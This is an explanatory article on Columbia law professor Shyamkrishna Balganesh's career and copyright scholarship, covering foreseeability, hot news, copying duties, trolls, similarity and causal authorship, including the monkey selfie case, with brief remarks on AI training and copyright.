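# Shyamkrishna Balganesh: career, copyright scholarship and comments on generative AI

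## Education, academic posts and honors

Shyamkrishna Balganesh is the Sol Goldman Professor of Law at Columbia Law School in New York, where he works on copyright, private law and legal theory. People who follow the disputes over generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music, mostly meet his name as that of a commentator. The legal education site TalksOnLaw, on its page *Prof. Shyam Balganesh*, offers a talk by him called "AI Models & Copyright Battles". It also quotes his remark that the process used to train AI models involves copying the dataset, and that "this raises copyright issues". (Training means adjusting a model on large amounts of data.)

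AI is a small part of his output. *Balganesh CV* (Balganesh, 2025) lists 53 articles and essays, two of them forthcoming at the time, and none has artificial intelligence in its title. His work bears on the AI disputes mainly because he had already written about authorship, including a 2017 article on when a person's act makes that person the author of a work. How that question applies to AI remains unsettled. In *Copyright law ‘struggling’ to parse AI’s ascendancy* (Harvard Law Today, June 2026), Harvard professor Rebecca Tushnet argued that American law has put off hard decisions about machine-assisted works for nearly 250 years, which makes it harder now to tell whether works produced with the help of AI can receive protection.

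### Copyright, common law and private law

US copyright protects works such as books, songs, photographs and computer programs if they are original and fixed. A work is original if the author created it without copying it from someone else and used at least a little creativity. It is fixed when it is recorded in a lasting form, such as paper, film or a computer file. Protection begins as soon as both conditions are met. It covers the author's expression but not the underlying facts, ideas and methods, which anyone may use.

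The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying and that courts judge by four statutory factors. In a typical lawsuit over copying, the owner has to prove that the defendant copied from the original and that the result is too similar to it in its protected parts. Because the owner has to prove copying, two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe.

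Common law is law that judges develop case by case, as opposed to law that a legislature enacts. Copyright in the United States rests on an act of Congress, so the common law might seem to have little to do with it. But Congress left a good deal unsaid. The statute requires originality without defining it, and the test for infringement comes almost entirely from judges. In *Intellectual Property and the Common Law* (2013), a volume that Balganesh edited, the contributors took "common law" in three senses: a method of reasoning, an approach to making rules, and a body of substantive law. The book's thesis, as Balganesh's publisher's summary puts it, is that intellectual property is "fundamentally a creation of the law", and that the law's basic building blocks can therefore help explain what it should be. (Intellectual property is the wider family of rights that also includes patents and trademarks.)

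Balganesh directs Columbia Law School's *Project on Private Law*, a research program. Private law covers the duties that people owe one another, chiefly in property, contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass), while public law governs the state and its dealings with citizens. The project defines private law broadly, by its "horizontal, inter-personal structure", and includes intellectual property law, anti-discrimination law and civil rights law. Including copyright is a choice, because many American lawyers regard it primarily as a policy for encouraging new works, with the public as its real beneficiary. A lawyer who treats it as private law starts instead with the author and the copier, and asks what one owes the other.

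### India, Oxford and Yale

Balganesh earned his first law degree at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, graduating first in his class in 2003 with medals for the highest grades, for intellectual property and for ethics. While a student, he clerked for three months in early 2002 for V.N. Khare, a judge of the Supreme Court of India. He then went to Balliol College, Oxford, as a Rhodes Scholar and earned the B.C.L., a graduate degree in law, with distinction in 2004 and an M.Phil. in 2005. His first listed article, on copyright and free expression, dates from his time at Oxford. In 2005 he worked as a legal consultant to the World Bank.

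He moved from Oxford to Yale Law School, where he earned a J.D. in 2007. While there, he was an editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and a research assistant to Yochai Benkler, who is best known for his work on how people produce information together online, often without relying on property rights. He was also a student fellow of the Information Society Project, a Yale center that studies law and new technology.

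In a profile Columbia Law School published when he joined its faculty, Balganesh said he became interested in intellectual property in India, as the country opened its markets and people began to argue about how patents and similar rights would affect drug discovery and national development. He said this made him think about "the connection between products of the mind and economic growth". Most of his writing since then has been about copyright.

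Balganesh chose scholarship over practice later, during a summer at a New York law firm. (The only firm in his CV is Cravath, Swaine & Moore, in 2006.) He enjoyed working on a patent case at trial, but kept wanting to take the legal research far beyond what the case required. One of the firm's partners had distinguished for him between "the bloodsport of the law and the magic of the law", and he decided he preferred the magic.

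### Chicago and Pennsylvania

His first academic post was at the University of Chicago Law School, where he was a Bigelow Fellow and Lecturer in Law from 2007 to 2009. American law schools use such fellowships to give future professors teaching experience and time to write. By the end of the fellowship, he had published in the *Harvard Law Review* and the *Yale Law Journal*.

The University of Pennsylvania Law School hired Balganesh as an assistant professor in 2009 and made him a full professor in 2014. He stayed until 2020. He co-directed the Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition from 2012 and the Penn Center for Asian Law from 2014. His courses included first-year property, copyright theory, modern American legal thought and a class called Patterns of Logic in the Law.

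Balganesh received Penn Law's A. Leo Levin Award for Excellence in an Introductory Course in 2015. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *2015 Penn Law Teaching Awards* (2015) printed comments from his students. One credited him with drawing out points in the cases that the student "never would've spotted", and another reported having read every case in full. He received the Robert A. Gorman Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2017, according to the Almanac's *Penn Law Teaching Awards*. The law school's dean had also recognized his research, naming him in the introduction to the Penn Law Journal's *Alumni Journal Fall 2016* (2016) as one of four scholars whose work the issue featured. The dean wrote that Balganesh was proposing copyright reforms that would restore the courts to the leading role in making infringement law.

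While at Penn, Balganesh filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) supporting the respondent in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, according to CKCLE's speaker biography, *Prof. Shyam Balganesh*. The Supreme Court case concerned whether the state of Georgia could hold copyright in the annotations to its official code. The respondent was a nonprofit that had put the annotated code online for free, and the Court ruled for it in 2020.

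### Columbia

Balganesh spent the fall of 2019 at Columbia as the Samuel Rubin Visiting Professor of Law and joined the permanent faculty on January 1, 2021. An earlier *Balganesh CV* (Balganesh, 2021) gives his title for that first month as Professor of Law; he took up the Sol Goldman chair in February. He told the law school that he had come back partly for its "unity of the legal discourse", by which he meant the faculty's habit of treating every area of law as relevant to every other. This approach matters to his own work because his articles on copyright constantly borrow from torts, contracts and property.

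He now directs or co-directs three programs at Columbia. He has been co-director of the Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts since 2021. The Kernochan Center's *Faculty and Staff* lists the other faculty director as Jane Ginsburg, a leading authority on copyright and a firm defender of authors' rights. The center's public events include an annual copyright lecture in memory of the trial lawyer Horace Manges. Balganesh has also directed the Program on Science, Technology and Intellectual Property Law since 2022 and the Project on Private Law since 2025. He teaches property, introductory intellectual property, legal methods and private law theory. He has said that when he calls on students without warning, he accepts any answer, even a wrong one, except "I don't know", which to him means "I don't want to think".

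Columbia Law School's *Faculty and Faculty Coordinator Directory* (2026) for the spring term still lists him among the full-time faculty. The most recent award in the "Honors and Awards" section of his faculty page, Columbia Law School's *Shyamkrishna Balganesh*, is the Gorman Award of 2017.

### The American Law Institute and the Brace Lecture

Much of his standing among copyright lawyers comes from professional bodies. The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, practitioners and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarize areas of law to guide courts. According to the institute's *Professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh*, he became an adviser to its Restatement of copyright in 2015 and was elected a member of the institute in 2017. Advisers comment on drafts that others write, so the role does not make him an author of the text or commit him to its positions. He has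 published on what is odd about restating a field that rests on a statute.

On December 4, 2023, Balganesh gave the 53rd Donald C. Brace Memorial Lecture, "The Judicial Method in Copyright", at Fordham Law School in New York, according to the Copyright Society. The society, an association of people who work in copyright, has run the series since 1970 in memory of a founder of the publisher Harcourt, Brace. Its *Donald C. Brace Memorial Lecture* lists the first lecturer as Melville Nimmer, whose treatise Balganesh now helps to write.

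### The treatise and the casebook

Balganesh writes parts of *Nimmer on Copyright* with David Nimmer, who has long kept the multivolume work up to date. American judges consult it, and often cite it, in copyright cases, and Columbia's profile called it the federal judiciary's "go-to source" on copyright. The sections they published in 2016 cover photographs, the overlap between patents and copyright, and *Baker v. Selden*, the 1879 case in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no monopoly over the system itself. In 2022 they added sections on actual copying, the part of an infringement claim in which the owner proves that the defendant copied the work. These sections are a small share of the whole, but they give Balganesh an audience among judges that few law review articles reach.

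Balganesh also co-writes *Intellectual Property in the New Technological Age*, a casebook, or textbook built from edited court decisions, for American law students. His co-authors are Peter Menell and Robert Merges of Berkeley and Mark Lemley of Stanford, and his CV lists editions from 2020 onward. The 2025 edition (Menell, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) has two volumes, with trade secrets and patents in the first and copyright, trademarks and state law in the second.

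The same four published an update, *2026 Supplement, Intellectual Property in the New Technological Age*, on July 10, 2026. In their abstract, Menell and colleagues list two 2026 Supreme Court decisions and changes to how the patent office reviews patents it has already granted. One of the decisions, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, concerns when a company is liable for copyright infringement by others, known as indirect liability.

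### Collaborators

Balganesh wrote most of his early articles alone. Since then, his most frequent coauthor has been Menell, with whom he published five articles between 2021 and 2024. They cover the Restatement of copyright, expert witnesses in software cases and the proof of copying, and two of them discuss fair use after a dispute over Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. Menell therefore coauthored much of Balganesh's fair use scholarship that bears on AI. Menell gave the Kernochan Center's annual lecture in March 2025, according to the center's *Manges Lectures*.

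With Gideon Parchomovsky, a Penn colleague who works on property and intellectual property, he wrote more generally about the common law, covering its structure and values, the role of equity (a body of flexible, judge-made remedies) in copyright, and unfair competition. Two other projects from his time at Penn had more empirical subjects. He wrote about judging whether two works are similar with Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a Penn professor who uses experimental psychology. With Jonah Gelbach, he disputed the alarm over "copyright trolls", a hostile name for people who bring infringement claims mainly to collect settlements.

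Balganesh has worked with Taisu Zhang of Yale on the history and theory of legal reasoning. In 2021 they published an essay on legal internalism, the view that law develops through lawyers' own forms of argument as well as outside forces. Balganesh's CV of September 2025 lists no coauthor for a second article on the subject, but Columbia Law School's *Content Posted in 2026* (2026) lists both of them.

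Balganesh has edited books with several other scholars. He produced a handbook on the limits and exceptions to copyright with Ng-Loy Wee Loon and Haochen Sun in 2021. In 2022 he, Ted Sichelman of the University of San Diego and Henry Smith of Harvard followed it with *Wesley Hohfeld A Century Later*, on the American jurist who divided the loose idea of a "right" into distinct relations between people. His CV announced *Intellectual Property and Private Law*, edited with Smith, a property scholar, and Poorna Mysoor, for 2026. According to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (2025), Mysoor's own *Copyright as Personal Property* argues that copyright resembles land and physical goods more than debts or shares. Balganesh and Mala Chatterjee, a philosopher on the Columbia law faculty who is developing a theory of authorship, also planned a research handbook on intellectual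 property and legal philosophy for 2026.

Balganesh has been writing a book on his own about how American copyright changed from a private right to something closer to public law. His CVs of April 2021 and September 2025 both list it as work in progress.

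## Copyright as a branch of private law: articles of 2009 to 2016

Between 2009 and 2016, Balganesh wrote a run of articles that treat copyright as a set of duties between persons. If that is what copyright is, the tools that judges use in disputes over accidents, broken contracts and trespass should help to explain it, and sometimes to improve it. (His 2017 article on authorship borrowed causation from tort law in the same way.)

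The rival view compares a copyright to land. Someone who walks onto another person's land is liable for trespass even if they do no harm and honestly believe the owner agreed to it. The Boston University law professor Gordon pointed out in *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction* (2009) that copyright infringement works in much the same way. A person who copies a substantial protected part of a work is liable without any proof of harm, and good faith is no excuse. In 1976 a court even found that George Harrison had infringed copyright by subconsciously copying an earlier tune in one of his songs.

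In *Debunking Blackstonian Copyright*, a review of a book by Neil Netanel, Balganesh (2009) challenged the idea of property as "sole and despotic dominion", a phrase from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. He preferred to see copyright as a conditional entitlement between two parties. His best-known article of that year proposed a new condition on that entitlement.

### Foreseeable copying

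In *Foreseeability and Copyright Incentives*, Balganesh (2009) proposed that copyright should reach only those uses that were reasonably foreseeable when the author created the work. Exclusive rights restrict access to a novel even though, once it exists, one more person can read it without taking it away from anyone else. The standard economic justification for this restriction is that the prospect of income leads people to write novels. But income from a use that nobody could have imagined at the time cannot have influenced the decision to write.

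The test is objective, meaning that a court would impute to the author what was generally known at the time. Before criticizing the proposal, Hughes (2009) explained in *Copyright and Its Rewards, Foreseen and Unforeseen* that the test does not take away windfalls from unexpected success. The purpose or technology of the use has to be foreseeable, but the amount of money it brings in does not. A singer who expected to sell no copies of a 2009 recording would still keep all the profits if it became a hit, because everyone in 2009 knew about CDs and downloads.

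Balganesh's example, which Gordon discusses, is a book written in 1970 that other people later turn into a film and a computer game. The film infringes because motion pictures were familiar in 1970. But in his view, neither the market for video games nor the technology for them existed or was anticipated then, so a court would probably find the game "unforeseeable in form and purpose", and the author could not stop it or demand a share.

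The example is not clear-cut. Gordon quotes a colleague, Gregg Macey, who noted that an inventor had applied for a patent on a video game in 1947 and that MIT students had built a two-player space battle game by the early 1960s. Engineers could have foreseen a market for video games by 1970, but most novelists probably could not. The outcome would therefore depend on how much knowledge of engineering a court imputed to a novelist.

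Balganesh found support for his test elsewhere in the common law. In negligence law, people are liable only for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, and a party who breaks a contract owes damages only for foreseeable losses. A closer precedent came from copyright disputes over old licenses, in which courts often hold that the author did not license the use of a technology unknown at the time of the contract. Balganesh proposed to treat the copyright itself as a kind of license, granted by the public to the author, and to read it just as narrowly.

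Hughes replied that the analogies support the opposite conclusion. In tort and contract, foreseeability limits what a person must pay, and owners of ordinary property keep unforeseen gains. For example, if a chemical stockpiled ten years ago turns out to be vital against climate change, its owner keeps the profit. In the license cases, the rule protects authors, because they keep the rights to their work in the new technology. Balganesh had noticed this asymmetry and called it an "anomaly", but his solution turns a rule that favors authors against them.

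The text of the Copyright Act is a more immediate obstacle. The Act's definition of a copy covers any means of recording a work "now known or later developed", and its definitions of performance and display are similarly open. As Hughes pointed out, Congress chose this wording to cover technologies it could not foresee. A court could therefore hardly adopt the proposal as a general reading of the statute, though this does not show that the proposal is bad policy. Hughes thought that courts could more realistically apply it within fair use. Some appeals courts already counted only harm to markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", which is close to asking what an author could have expected.

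Even there, the proposal departs from existing law when a new technology replaces an old market instead of creating a new one. Suppose a band made a record in 1975, expecting income from record sales, and file sharing later destroyed those sales. That income may well have been the reason they made the record, but under Balganesh's test they could not sue over the file sharing if it was unforeseeable in 1975. Both critics raised this objection, which is the most damaging one because it relies on his own premise. If copyright exists to protect the income that motivates authors, it should protect that income from unforeseen threats too.

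Balganesh had anticipated the problem, arguing that markets for unforeseeable uses would probably draw largely on new demand rather than replace existing sales. That is true of some technologies, such as image search, but not of others, such as music downloads. Hughes added that authors who have lived through several upheavals can expect more, even if they cannot say what these will be, and can take them into account when deciding whether to create. Balganesh had already answered in the article that copyright need not "validate every ex ante estimate or expectation of a creator", but Hughes considered this the very question in dispute.

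The test also depends on how broadly a court describes the use. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for the film *Fantasia*. Decades later his publisher sued over the videocassette, and in 1998 a federal appeals court reasoned that a small market for watching films at home, on unwieldy reels, had existed in 1939. If home reels make videocassettes foreseeable, very little is unforeseeable, and the test changes almost nothing. Balganesh responded that tort law copes with the same difficulty. It does, but only after a very long line of decisions.

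Hughes also thought the proposal would help large companies at the expense of individual authors. A search engine for books needs recent titles as well as old ones, and for the recent ones the search engine was foreseeable. Its operator would therefore still have to bargain with Random House, which keeps adding new books to its catalog, but could ignore the estate of James Baldwin. Authors' lawyers would also adapt, by writing lists of "foreseen markets" into contracts and placing articles about future technologies in trade magazines. If the aim is to free older works for new uses, Hughes concluded, a shorter copyright term would do it with less litigation, since the prospect of money thirty years away does little to motivate anyone.

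Gordon was more sympathetic. She agreed that copyright should move away from the trespass model and offered her own reason, as a hypothesis that needed testing. People generally work harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A stranger who uses land often damages it or gets in the owner's way, so the owner notices and either bargains or objects. Using a song may do no harm, so its owner has less reason to seek out the user and offer a license. Copyright owners are therefore less likely than landowners to ensure that others put their property to its most valuable uses.

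This supports Balganesh's dissatisfaction with trespass, but Gordon preferred a different remedy, requiring many copyright plaintiffs to prove harm. She also doubted that the moment of creation was the right time to test what an author could foresee. A writer's main investment comes earlier, in years of training and discarded drafts, and moving the test back to that point would leave even fewer foreseeable markets. A harm requirement handles the case of the 1975 record better than a foreseeability test does, because the band could show that file sharing had reduced its sales.

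### Property in news

Balganesh next turned to *International News Service v. Associated Press*, a 1918 Supreme Court decision that gave news agencies some protection for facts. Copyright protects the wording of a news story but not the news in it. During the First World War, British and French forces barred the International News Service from gathering news in their countries. Its staff began reading dispatches the Associated Press posted on bulletin boards in New York. They put the facts in their own words and sent them west, where the three-hour time difference helped member newspapers get them into print.

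Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the Court, held that this was unlawful. According to Justia's summary of the decision, an agency that gathers news at its own expense has a "quasi-property" in that news against a rival in the same business, but not against the public once it has published the news. The decision led to the "hot news" doctrine, under which some states let a news business sue a direct competitor for taking time-sensitive facts.

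In *Hot News*, Balganesh (2011) rejected as a myth many readers' view that the case had created property in news. He read the decision as a mixture of two older bodies of law, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. The first governs dishonest or improper conduct between business rivals, and the second requires people to give up gains they have no right to keep. On this reading, Pitney was concerned with how one competitor had treated another and did not need to decide who owned the news.

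Balganesh connected the rule to the economics of newspapers. Only the largest papers could have afforded to gather all the news alone, so newspapers formed associations to share the cost. These arrangements are harder to sustain if an outsider can take the results without paying. A rule that restrains competitors for a short time protects the arrangements and leaves readers free to repeat what they have read. *What role does property law occupy in hot news* (2012), a commentary on the debate, attributes to Balganesh the further claim that unjust enrichment serves the news industry better than a property right would.

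Richard Epstein, who had defended Pitney's opinion in a 1992 article, thought that Balganesh had reached the right result by the wrong reasoning. In *The Protection of "Hot News"*, Epstein (2011) denied that there was any myth to dispel. He argued that property need not bind the whole world, and that Pitney had created a form of it that bound only direct competitors, and only until the news went stale. Epstein drew a comparison with farming, where people will not sow a field if anyone may harvest it. Pitney had used the same image when he wrote that the INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown".

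Epstein also argued that neither of Balganesh's two sources fits the facts. The traditional law of unfair competition deals with deception, such as passing off one's own goods as a rival's, but the problem would have remained even if the INS had credited its competitor. Unjust enrichment typically covers a person who pays a bill twice or confers some other benefit by mistake, but here the INS took the benefit itself. The newspapers had also already solved the problem of sharing costs by forming their associations, one with about 950 members and the other with about 400, and by the time of the lawsuit these associations were simply two large rivals.

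This last criticism is weaker than the others. An association can solve its members' cost problem and still break up later if newspapers find they can get the same news without paying dues. But Epstein was right that the INS case fits awkwardly with older law, and Balganesh himself described the doctrine as a hybrid.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "property", since both scholars accepted a right that bound only competitors. The label matters more for remedies. An owner can usually get an injunction, a court order to stop, while a claim for unjust enrichment ordinarily leads to a payment. Balganesh complained that the Supreme Court had "summarily affirmed" an injunction without considering alternatives. The label also affects how far the rule extends. Epstein would have applied it to fashion, and thought that Judge Learned Hand was wrong in 1929 to refuse a silk maker protection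 for patterns that sold for a single season. A rule based on the shared costs of newsgathering gives much less support for extending protection to fashion.

In June 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a hot news claim by Barclays and other banks against Theflyonthewall.com, which published their stock recommendations before the banks released them to the general public. The site named the bank behind each recommendation. The court held that federal copyright law displaced the claim, and Balganesh responded with an essay on the hot news doctrine's "uncertain future".

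### The duty not to copy

Hot news was a small field in which the duty bound only competitors. In *The Obligatory Structure of Copyright Law* (Balganesh, 2012), written for a *Harvard Law Review* symposium on private law, Balganesh applied the same approach to copyright as a whole. He began with the duty not to copy, rather than with the owner's exclusive rights as lawyers usually do. He argued that everyone but the owner has this duty and that the owner's right is its counterpart.

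A duty not to copy explains why, when two poets independently write the same poem, the second is not liable to the first. The second poet copied nothing and so did not breach the duty. If copyright gave an author control over the poem as a thing, in the way that a landowner controls a field, the second poet would be liable even without copying.

The account also changes the place of public policy in copyright. A plaintiff sues because the defendant has wronged that plaintiff, not to represent the public's interest in having more books. Balganesh still considered the public interest relevant. He argued that copyright can pursue incentives and other goals through the relationship between plaintiff and defendant, and that several values can coexist within it. Judges would give effect to these goals when deciding what counts as wrongful copying.

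*The Normativity of Copying in Copyright Law* (Balganesh 2012) showed how this might work in practice. After a plaintiff proves copying, a court must decide whether the two works are "substantially similar", meaning whether the defendant took too much. Balganesh described this step as a way of ranking values, in which courts can consider both the social benefits of copyright and the author's personal connection to the work, while giving priority to the social benefits across the system as a whole.

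In his response, *Copyright is not about Copying* (2012), Abraham Drassinower of the University of Toronto disputed the central claim. He identified three parts to Balganesh's argument: copyright has a two-party structure, the wrong of copying is at the center of that structure, and the structure is compatible with using copyright to pursue social goals. The difficulty with the second part is that copying alone cannot be the wrong if copyright law permits so much of it. Anyone may copy the facts in a history book, the idea behind a novel or, within limits, the passages that a critic needs to quote.

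Balganesh's account can absorb this if the duty is understood more narrowly, as a duty not to copy too much of the author's protected expression without a good reason. But then most of the work falls to the words "too much" and "good reason", which private law structure does not define. The third part of his argument is also open to attack from both sides. A strict private law theorist will say that a duty shaped by social goals is just policy under another name, and an economist will ask what the duty adds to the policy. Balganesh later returned to the debate with *The Immanent Rationality of Copyright Law*, his review of Drassinower's book *What's Wrong with Copying?*

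### Copyright trolls

When a duty is owed to a particular person, that person may choose not to enforce it, and copyright owners constantly make that choice. They ignore fans who post drawings of a film character, or teachers who hand out a newspaper article. Suing may cost more than it would recover, the copying may be good publicity, or a lawsuit may drive away customers. Copyright rules are strict, but they are tolerable in daily life partly because owners so often don't enforce them.

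In "The Uneasy Case Against Copyright Trolls" (2013), Balganesh argued that trolls upset this balance by suing over copying that an ordinary owner would let pass. A troll makes its money from infringement claims, so it has no readers to offend and no sales that free publicity might increase. The case against trolls is "uneasy" because a troll may be enforcing a valid right against someone who did infringe.

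The best-known example at the time was Righthaven, a company that acquired claims over articles from the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* and began suing bloggers and small websites in 2010. Statutory damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so even defendants with good arguments had reason to settle. Courts stopped the company in 2011 after finding that the newspaper's owner had kept real control of the copyrights and had given Righthaven little more than the right to sue.

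In "Copyright Infringement Markets", also from 2013, Balganesh argued for letting third parties buy or invest in infringement claims. Many authors cannot afford to sue, and an investor could help them enforce their rights. The two articles are in some tension, since a business that buys claims for profit might be a useful investor or a troll, depending on whether the author would have wanted to bring those claims.

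By 2015 the argument had moved to a different kind of lawsuit, filed against groups of unnamed internet users. Matthew Sag's *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* documented a steep rise in these cases, many of them over pornographic films. The plaintiffs collected the internet addresses of people who appeared to be sharing a film, obtained the subscribers' names from their internet providers, and offered to settle. This was a serious concern because an internet address identifies the subscriber, who may not be the person who downloaded the film. An innocent subscriber might well pay to avoid being named in a public lawsuit about pornography.

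Balganesh and Jonah Gelbach replied in 2016 with "Debunking the Myth of the Copyright Troll Apocalypse". Sag's figures are good evidence that these suits had become a large part of the federal copyright docket. They are weaker evidence of a crisis in copyright itself, because a few plaintiffs can file many cases, and a count of filings does not show how many defendants had infringed. These suits also differ from those that troubled Balganesh in 2013. Film companies do not generally tolerate the sharing of whole films, so suing over it does not upset a balance of tolerated copying, even when the methods used to extract a settlement are unfair.

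### Judging similarity

Whether a defendant has breached the duty not to copy usually depends on substantial similarity between the two works, which a jury often decides. By then the jurors have heard a good deal about the parties that has no bearing on how alike the works are. They may know, for example, that the defendant admitted to copying or that the plaintiff spent years on the original.

In experiments reported in "Judging Similarity" (2014), Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found that people who learned that a work had been copied, or how much labor went into the original, tended to see the two works as more similar. Laboratory participants do not deliberate as a jury does or hear arguments from lawyers, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain. The effect would hurt defendants, because a jury normally considers similarity only after hearing the evidence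 of copying.

That order of proof comes largely from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of stealing from his songs. The trial judge dismissed the case without a trial, but the appeals court reversed, in an opinion by Judge Jerome Frank that divided infringement into two questions. The first was whether Porter had copied at all, and here a jury could consider his access to Arnstein's songs and hear experts compare the music. The second was whether he had taken too much, which depended on the reaction of ordinary listeners and made expert analysis irrelevant.

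Balganesh criticized this framework in "The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis" (2016). He traced it to Frank's views about trials and fact-finding, and in particular to a dispute among the judges over when a court may decide a case without a trial. Judge Charles Clark, who dissented, favored wider use of that power. Because the framework leaves the decisive question to lay listeners' impressions, judges struggle to dismiss even weak claims, and later courts have little reasoning to build on.

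Frank's second question has a sensible rationale, despite its unattractive origin. Songwriters earn their living from ordinary listeners, so it matters whether those listeners would accept one song in place of another. That is a reason to ask how the audience would react, but it does not require asking jurors who have just heard that the defendant copied.

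## Authorship, courts and legal reasoning: work from 2017 to 2026

In *Causing Copyright*, Balganesh (2017) asked what a person has to do to count as the author of a work. In the infringement cases he had written about up to 2016, the parties argued over what the defendant had done and seldom about the plaintiff, because courts generally presume that the person who claims to have written a song did write it.

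Copyright arises as soon as someone creates and fixes a work, so no official has to examine it first. If a dispute reaches court, the judge looks mainly at the work itself and asks whether it shows a little creativity. An artist who accidentally knocks a palette of paints onto a canvas may leave a pattern as striking as a deliberate one, and a judge applying the originality test cannot easily tell the two apart. Balganesh found it odd that courts openly ask who caused an accident, a crime or even an infringement, but have no copyright doctrine for asking who caused the work.

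Nineteenth-century judges were more willing to address the question. In 1866 a federal court in New York refused to protect a photograph because it attributed the image to "the chemical force of light". In 1883 an English court had to decide who had authored a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of the photography firm claimed authorship, but they had neither attended nor supervised the shoot, and the court looked instead for the "effective cause" of the picture. The US Supreme Court cited that decision with approval a year later, when it upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, whom Sarony had posed.

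One of these cases is *Cummins v. Bond*, an English decision reported in 1927, about a psychic who wrote at great speed while in a trance and attributed the text to a spirit. The judge did not dispute this, and remarked that the true originator was "some being no longer inhabiting this world". He still held that the psychic was the author, because the text would not have existed in readable form without her.

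Balganesh argued that modern courts still reason about causes, but under other names: originality, the rules on joint works, and the rule that an employer is the author of what employees create as part of their jobs. He wanted to make this reasoning an explicit, separate condition of protection, which a plaintiff would have to prove if someone contested it. He thought the main benefit would be that judges gave their real reasons, and he did not expect many results to change.

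### Creation in fact and legal creation

The proposal follows negligence law, which divides causation into two parts. Suppose a company sells a faulty computer, and the customer is hurt in a car crash on the way to the repair shop. The fault is a factual cause of the injury, because without it the customer would not have made the trip. A court would still probably refuse to hold the company liable, because the crash has little to do with why the law requires companies to make computers carefully.

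Creation in fact, Balganesh's version of the factual question, is whether this particular work would exist without the claimant's acts. It doesn't matter whether someone else might have produced a similar one. A poet who writes alone easily passes this test, but the owner of a private beach who finds a pattern in the sand does not, because the waves would have made it anyway. Balganesh counted only human acts, excluding those of animals, machines and spirits, because copyright gives people credit for what they create and an incentive to create more.

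For works with several contributors he added a test that the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed. Under it, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The test is useful when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The simpler test gives the absurd result that neither fire was a cause, because removing either one would not have saved the house.

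Balganesh thought that two painters working on one canvas raised the same difficulty, but they probably don't. Without one of the painters there might still have been a picture, but not this one, and he had already said that only the particular work matters. Both painters are therefore causes under the simpler test, and the additional test is less useful in copyright than in tort.

Legal creation decides most of the hard cases. It asks whether someone who caused a work in fact should count as its author, given what copyright is for. Balganesh proposed three grounds for saying no:

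- **Control.** The claimant had too little control over the part of the process in which the expression took shape.
- **Disproportionality.** Authorship would give the claimant far more than the contribution deserves. A script consultant who became a joint author of a feature film, for example, would own as large a share as the director.
- **Personality conflation.** Treating the claimant as the author would obscure other people's creative choices. If a novel becomes a film, the film becomes a children's story and someone translates the story, the novelist is a factual cause of the translation but should not be its author.

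Each of these grounds comes from a different theory of copyright. Control reflects the idea that copyright exists to encourage creation, disproportionality the idea that people should get what they deserve, and personality conflation the idea that a work expresses its author's personality. Balganesh hoped that judges could apply the grounds without choosing among the theories. But any one ground can disqualify a claimant, so an author has to satisfy all three theories. This makes the test stricter than any one theory alone, and makes his prediction that it would change few results less certain.

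### The monkey selfie

Balganesh's main example is a photograph that a macaque took of itself. David Slater, a wildlife photographer, had spent several days following a group of macaques in Indonesia. They were too nervous for him to photograph their faces up close, so he put his camera with a wide-angle lens on a tripod, set it to autofocus and moved away. The monkeys came to play with the camera, and one pressed the shutter button.

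In 2014, while Slater was considering suing a website that had posted the picture, the US Copyright Office announced that a photograph taken by a monkey has no human author. According to Balganesh's CV, he gave a talk called "Copyright Law and the Challenge of the Monkey Selfie" at a Texas conference in 2016.

Slater passes the test of creation in fact, because the photograph would not exist if he had not set up the camera. The monkey was the more immediate cause, but the test requires only that a human be responsible. Slater fails the test of legal creation because he did not control the expression in the picture, which depended on animals he was not directing. Balganesh held that the answer would be the same even if their behavior had been completely predictable. Slater might have been the author if he had directed a trained monkey.

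The Copyright Office reached the same result for a weaker reason. In Balganesh's reading, the Office disqualified Slater because he had not pressed the button himself. But courts have often recognized authors who did not operate the camera, including a film director whose crew shot the underwater scenes.

The control requirement is harder to justify in Slater's case. Balganesh reasoned that people who have little control over a work were probably not drawn to create it by the prospect of copyright. That is true of the artist with the palette, but Slater was a professional who had gone to Indonesia to photograph monkeys and had arranged his camera to get a close-up. The reasoning also fits poorly with photographers who leave out a camera that an animal triggers by walking past. Balganesh accepted that many protected works involve some luck and said that courts should weigh control against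 chance. He did not say how much control is enough, and a judge could reasonably find that Slater's choice of lens, settings and position was sufficient.

The courts never decided whether Slater was the author. An animal rights group brought the lawsuit that made the photograph famous, *Naruto v. Slater*, claiming that the monkey owned the copyright. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2018 by holding that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act.

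### Reception and AI output

Scholars who discussed the article mostly agreed that causation already played a role in copyright. The proposed remedy, a new condition of protection, was more controversial because it is a lot to ask of judges who are applying an act of Congress. Balganesh answered that the Constitution and the Copyright Act make authorship central without defining it, and that judges had developed the originality requirement in the same way. Judges could more modestly acknowledge the causal reasoning they already use, without adding a formal element or a burden of proof.

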